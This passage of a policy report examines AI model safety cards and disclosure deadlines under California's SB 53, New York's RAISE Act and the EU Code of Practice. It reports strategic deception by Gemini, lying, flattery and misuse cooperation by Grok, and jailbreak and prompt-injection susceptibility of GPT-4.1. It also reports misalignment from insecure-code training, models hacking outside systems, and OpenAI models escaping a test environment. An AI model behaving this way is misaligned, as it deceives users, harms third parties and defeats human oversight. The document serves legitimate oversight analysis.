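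This result weakens an earlier reassurance from Google. In November, outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. Three months later, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at situational awareness, so Google's argument depended more on the model being poor at stealth. Google tested whether 3.1 Pro had the skills to evade control, but the model's card gives no new result on how often it deceives people.

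Most of the other results were reassuring, and the model reached no capability threshold. Deep Think did considerably worse on cyberattacks than ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro once Google accounted for its higher running cost. It was no more persuasive than Gemini 3 Pro in Google's manipulation tests, and its automated content-safety scores moved by less than half a percentage point. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's information on weapons as "occasionally actionable". It called the new model's "highly accurate and actionable", but still not complete enough to help an attacker significantly.

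Ordinary subscribers probably lost little that week. The situational-awareness result mattered more to the selected companies and researchers with API access, because they could connect the model to other software and let it act. The result would have given them a good reason to deny the model access to its configuration files.

### Lying, flattery and misuse in Grok

The Grok results were more relevant to ordinary customers. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI compared the new model with Grok 4 and, on some tests, Grok 4.1. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

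| What xAI measured | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicting its own beliefs under pressure to lie (MASK) | 43 | – | 27 |
| Changing its answer after a misleading hint from the user | 7 | – | 4 |
| Giving substantially different answers to users with opposite beliefs | 36 | – | 35 |
| Endorsing a user's delusions | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Cooperating with misuse in chat | 19 | 33 | 14 |
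| Cooperating with misuse when acting as an agent | 16 | 24 | 18 |
| The same, when the operator's instructions encourage misuse | 16 | 20 | 32 |

Grok 4 lied in 43% of its answers on MASK. The test deliberately puts the model under pressure to lie, so this doesn't mean that 43% of its ordinary answers were lies. The result was within the 50% limit that xAI set in its August 2025 framework. But it would have been useful in July to a customer who wanted honest summaries of awkward facts, and xAI had published no safety documents for the model by then.

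The two sycophancy tests gave different results on how much Grok improved. Grok 4.20 was less likely than Grok 4 to adopt a user's wrong answer to a factual question, but about as likely to adjust its answer to match a user's opinions, for example about whether aliens exist.

The last four rows come from staged scenarios that xAI ran with auditing software built on a 2026 tool, so the company could not have included these results in a Grok 4 card in 2025. The results matter more for Grok 4.20. It followed its operator's instructions more closely than Grok 4 did, which also made it twice as likely to cooperate with misuse when those instructions encouraged it. In another test, attackers' planted instructions succeeded 33% of the time. The model also went along with 30% of openly malicious tasks, such as fraud, when acting as an agent. Anyone who let the beta read their email in the five to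 nine weeks before the card came out was taking a risk and had no way to look it up.

The dual-use results were less surprising by April 2026. On a virology troubleshooting test, Grok 4 scored 55% and Grok 4.20 scored 54%, compared with 22% for the human baseline. xAI warned that such baselines probably understate what specialists can do, and it had added filters for restricted biology and chemistry. The newer model solved 53% of a set of hacking exercises, up from 43%, which xAI judged no better than other leading models. xAI incorrectly wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than humans on questions about cloning genes. Its own table shows 67% for the model and 60% for humans.

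So Grok 4.20's card had little new information about dangerous capabilities but a good deal about misbehaviour. The trend is also hard to follow into later models. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI reported a dishonesty rate of only 0.67%, but it had stopped counting obvious role-play as lying. The new rule is sensible, since obvious role-play isn't meant to deceive. But without an older model's score under the same rule, readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% was real improvement.

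### Outside tests of GPT-4.1

Outsiders filled part of the gap left by the missing GPT-4.1 card. The first report, SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), came out on 22 April, eight days after the launch and three weeks before OpenAI published any scores of its own. SplxAI, which sells security testing, set up a chatbot for a fictional finance company, gave it detailed safety instructions, and ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios in 11 categories against both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

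SplxAI reported that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse, but it gives two accounts of the tripling. In its summary, the company says that swapping the model without changing the instructions more than doubled the number of failed tests, and that editing the instructions along the lines of OpenAI's guide tripled it. Later in the post, it attributes the tripling to the unchanged instructions. Nobody else can check which account is right because SplxAI kept its full list of scenarios secret. It also had a commercial interest in finding problems. The direction of the result is still believable, because OpenAI's own scores later showed that GPT-4.1 was weaker than GPT-4o against the most effective jailbreaks.

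OpenAI's guide explained that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than earlier models, and SplxAI got much better results after rewriting the chatbot's instructions from scratch. The rewrite took its team four to five hours, according to CyberScoop. Customers could have rewritten their own instructions on launch day, but OpenAI published the guide separately from the launch announcement, which according to SplxAI didn't mention any need to change instructions.

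Other researchers studied what happens when a customer trains GPT-4.1 further on bad data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Chinese models. The researchers trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. They then asked every copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. For all four models, the copy trained on insecure code gave worse-aligned answers, even though the questions weren't about code.

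Standard tests can miss the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless data. In a coding context, GPT-4.1 gave more misaligned answers the more insecure code the mix contained. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed much the same pattern, although DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared well behaved in standard tests.

These experiments are weak evidence that OpenAI hid something about GPT-4.1. They used altered copies of the model, other companies' models have the same weakness, and the experiments were done a year after the launch. An OpenAI system card from April 2025 might well have missed the problem. The results are useful to customers who plan to train the model on their own code.

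OpenAI did respond to one outside test. In the summer of 2025, it and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models such as o3 resistant to jailbreaks, while general chat models like GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse. This is another reason not to rely on o3's results for GPT-4.1. OpenAI (2025) agreed that Anthropic had found areas to improve and said that GPT-5 was significantly better at resisting misuse. It also cautioned that such tests are deliberately difficult and don't show how often models misbehave in the real world. That caution is fair, but the results came out on 27 August, 135 days after GPT-4.1's launch, and many businesses had already adopted the model by then.

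### How far outside testing can replace a card

Outside testers are good at comparing models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to provoke misbehaviour on at least 14 models from six developers, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Customers can't easily make such comparisons from the companies' cards, because each company picks its own tests and changes them over time. Anthropic competes with the other five developers, though, so it would be better if a neutral body repeated the work.

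Outside tests can also find problems that the developer missed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes cases in which leading models tried to break into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and sometimes succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had published a card for GPT-5.6 on launch day, so outside tests are still needed even when a card is published on time.

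Outsiders have much more trouble ruling out dangerous capabilities in a chatbot than showing that it can be manipulated. They usually test the product as the company sells it, and if it refuses a question about viruses, they can't tell whether it could have answered. OpenAI got its highest virology score for Deep Research from a version that it never released. Google let invited testers turn off some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's filters, but this didn't remove the refusals it had trained into the model.

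Outsiders also can't find out what a company knew when it decided to launch. SplxAI showed in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse than GPT-4o, but it couldn't show whether OpenAI had seen the same weakness before the 14 April launch and judged it acceptable, or had never looked for it. Only OpenAI has the dated test results needed to find out.

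## How the law now defines when a document is due

A law can require a company to report its results by a set date, which none of the voluntary pledges did. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

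The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply and contains the EU's rules on when to report.

### Which models California's law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the definitions Counsel Stack reproduces. This applies regardless of how well the model performs or whether the same company sells a stronger one.

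Later training counts towards the total, including "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model is above the threshold even though the base model was below it. Once a base model is above the threshold, so is every version the developer builds on it, however small the change.

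The definition is less clear about a small model trained on a larger model's answers. It doesn't mention the computing power used to train the larger model, so the small model could gain many of the larger one's abilities and still fall below the threshold.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is covered, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose how much computing power they used. The threshold may also change, because from January 2027 the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider, among other things, whether developers can work out in advance if the law will apply to them. That is easier with a threshold based on computing power than with one based on abilities, because a company plans its computing power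 before training starts, while nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists.

### What counts as deploying a model

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified older one. Deploying a model means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

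The statute sets no minimum audience, so a release to a single outside customer is enough to make the document due. It also has no category for experimental, preview or beta releases, so a developer can delay the document for one of these only if the release falls within the exception.

The exception plainly covers a testing firm that gets early access to look for faults. A developer could argue that it also covers a public experiment, since feedback from users helps to improve the model. The statute doesn't specify whose purpose counts, the developer's or the user's. The argument fails if the user's purpose counts, because most people open a chatbot to get something done for themselves. If the developer's purpose counts, the argument might succeed, but the developer would have to show that feedback was its main aim, which would be hard if it was also promoting the model as the best in the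 world.

It is harder to say when a document is due in a staged launch. In October 2026 Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders before anyone else, partly to adjust its guardrails. It was reasonable not to publish a model card during that stage, but SB 53 may be stricter. If the defenders got the model mainly to protect their own systems, that counted as deployment, and a report was due at once provided the model was above the law's threshold.

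### What the report has to contain

The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It could fit on one web page and doesn't need to include test results.

A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, explain how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else they did to follow their own framework. A system card or model card that includes this information satisfies the law.

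The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control. A card could therefore comply fully without mentioning flattery or false statements. The law does not require most of what customers learned from the Grok 4.20 card.

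Under SB 53, developers can redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law has no provision for publishing the report late.

The law also prohibits a large frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A spokesperson now has a legal reason to check that existing evaluations cover a new release before telling a journalist that they do.

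### Updates and penalties

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but it doesn't define the term. A large developer must write its own test for when a model has changed enough to need a new report, publish that test in its framework, and follow it. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a test.

This is the weakest part of the law for anyone challenging the claim that an update is minor. A company can choose a loose test, such as requiring a new report only when a model reaches a higher capability threshold. It can also change the test later, but if that materially changes its framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define a "material modification" of a framework either.

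Large frontier developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if they fail to publish a required document, make a prohibited statement or break their own framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The section has no penalty for smaller frontier developers that skip the basic report.

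The maximum fine is less than a day's revenue even for the smallest company that could have to pay it, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the reduction among the changes lawmakers made in response to opposition. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee called the result "very light-touch". For a large company, the damage to its reputation from being found in violation may well be worse than the fine.

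### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and "deploy", including the exception for development and evaluation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* has the same deadline and contents for the transparency report as California's law, and the same rules on redaction. The act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it would be hard to keep a chatbot available nationwide outside its scope.

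New York's maximum penalties are higher, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Again, they apply only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can seek them. Large developers must also file a statement listing their owners and contact details with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and pay a share of the office's running costs. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

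That office may matter more than the fines. It can make rules to implement the act and consider requiring developers to report or publish more. It could perhaps define "substantially modified" by rule, though it might have to defend the rule in court. California's lawmakers, by contrast, removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered.

### The European Model Report

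The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code with a statement from the experts who led its drafting. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these rules, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or let developers contest the presumption quickly.

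A developer that signs the Code writes a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market. It must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to the report by the day the model goes on the market. The developer can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

The Model Report must contain far more than California's summary. The developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also provide all the test results needed to understand the risks, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

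The public may see none of the report that a developer gives the regulator. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and the Code sets no date for that summary. A developer can therefore give the regulator a thorough report and launch a model in Europe without publishing anything for a hospital or school to read.

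A developer can deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must also submit an interim report without delay, explaining why it decided to proceed and whether the model changes risks more widely. The full risk assessment must still be complete before the model goes on the market. The extension is for writing up tests, so a company that hasn't finished them can't use it.

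The rules for updates are stricter than California's. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the case for accepting its risks, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. For its most capable models, the developer must also give the AI Office an updated report every six months. The exceptions OpenAI lists in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, such as a stronger model coming within a month, come from the Code.

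### Models that are similar to safe ones

The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have passed the full assessment, with its report already submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

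The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. Second, the model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Third, the developer must know of no other difference, for instance in safeguards or behaviour, that would materially increase the risk.

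If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators or a public summary, and it can skip the six-monthly updates if the model qualifies for every risk identified. The developer must still give the AI Office a Model Report that explains how the model meets the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

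This is a more careful version of two reasons developers gave in 2025: that a model is weaker than one already tested, and that an earlier document covers it. The Code accepts both in principle but requires the company to prove them to a regulator. Its weakness is that models already on sale in July 2025 can serve as references even if they never had a full assessment under the Code.

### The reasons under each set of rules

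All the rules came after the 2025 launches, so the table shows how they would have applied to those launches. California and New York share a column because their laws use the same wording on these points.

| Reason | 2025 case | California, and New York from 2027 | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental label | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Report due on launch day if the model is over 10^26 operations; the exception probably doesn't apply | Model Report due when the model goes on the market; no exception for experiments |
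| Not a frontier model | GPT-4.1 | Only computing power counts, and OpenAI gave no figure at launch | Due if the model is covered; public summary unnecessary if it is "similarly safe or safer" |
| Update to a documented model | o3-pro | Due only if the developer's own test makes it "substantially modified" | Due before release if the change undermines the case for accepting the risks |
| Report to follow | Deep Research | No delay allowed for a covered model | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report and the AI Office's agreement that the developer is acting in good faith |

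Calling a model experimental is the weakest reason for delaying its document under these rules. The experts who drafted the Code named Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model whose provider has these obligations, so the European rules fairly clearly cover it. Whether the American rules do depends on a number that only Google can confirm. Even with the European extension, Google's card would have been a day late, because 15 business days from 25 March 2025 ended on 15 April and the card came out on 16 April.

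Without a training compute figure for GPT-4.1, we can't tell whether American law would require a report for it. The model would need one if its training took more than 10^26 operations, even though it is weaker than o3, and would otherwise be exempt despite its huge audience.

In Europe, if GPT-4.1 was covered, OpenAI would probably have tried to show that it was similarly safe to a reference model. The obvious reference, o3, went on sale two days after GPT-4.1, so OpenAI would have had to file o3's Model Report first. With o1 as the reference, the case looks reasonable for biology knowledge, since GPT-4.1 scored lower on advanced science questions. It looks weak for hacking if SWE-bench Verified is a relevant benchmark, because GPT-4.1 clearly beat o1 on it. GPT-4.1 was also much easier to jailbreak on StrongReject, and that known difference could rule out the exemption for any risk that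 depends on the model refusing requests.

The two systems could easily treat o3-pro differently. OpenAI kept the same underlying model and gave it more computing power per answer. Under a Californian framework, that could sensibly fall short of a substantial modification. The EU Code lists extra computing power as a possible reason to update, so OpenAI would have had to judge whether the gain was material. The modest benchmark scores suggest the gain wasn't material.

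Neither the American nor the European rules would have done much about the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. Flattery isn't a catastrophic risk as American law defines it. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it would have had no result to put in a European report.

Whether a document is late can depend on where the model launches, as OpenAI's Deep Research shows. OpenAI first launched it on 2 February 2025, opened it to subscribers in the European Economic Area on 5 February, and published the system card on 25 February. On timing alone, OpenAI would have met the extended European deadline of 26 February, 15 business days after the European launch, but would have missed California's by 23 days if the model was over the American threshold.

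In 2026, with SB 53 in force, Google released its Deep Think upgrade a week before the matching model card, and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 six days before its card. If those models meet the law's threshold, and if Google's own criteria made the Deep Think upgrade a substantial modification, reports were due on the day of release. A late card doesn't prove a violation, though, because a company can publish the required details elsewhere on its website.

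### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 was about a model that had a system card. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's *Preparedness Framework*. According to the more cautious system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but treated it as if it had.

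The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment when a model is rated High for cybersecurity. A misaligned model is one that might deceive people, hide its abilities or sabotage safety research. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before launch. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so failing to do so would also violate the law.

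Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. OpenAI said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy, and it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

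The Midas Project doubted the finding about autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't think the framework was ambiguous at all. He also questioned the Deep Think release that month.

OpenAI may have always intended its reading, but it could have amended the framework before launch and published its reasons, which SB 53 allows. Instead, it explained the rule in the card for the first model the rule affected, which made the explanation look like an excuse. The statute's good-faith exception covers statements about compliance but not breaches of a framework, so if the Midas Project's reading is right, an honest mistake would still be a violation, though perhaps a less severe one.

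The case gives companies another reason to write vague frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than choosing a safety plan, being honest about it and not violating it.

### Enforcement and proposed changes

In February 2026, California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the complaint had led to anything. In July, after two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly put its misalignment safeguards in place. This time their doubts were about large-scale use inside the company.

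*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers the law and OpenAI's record that August but doesn't mention a fine or a lawsuit. The state may still have acted, because an investigation can stay confidential for a long time. No public decision has yet settled what "substantially modified" means or how a court would read an unclear framework.

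OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California on 21 August 2026 to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, to catch serious incidents such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Fortune that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He added that the protections might still be needed. OpenAI had made a similar point about costs a year earlier, while arguing for fewer state rules.

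OpenAI's proposals address a gap in SB 53. The law ties the public report to deployment, but the Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test. Large developers send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see it. As Quiroz-Gutierrez describes them, though, the proposals wouldn't change when a model's report is due, define a substantial modification, or make companies disclose whether a model is over the 10^26 threshold.
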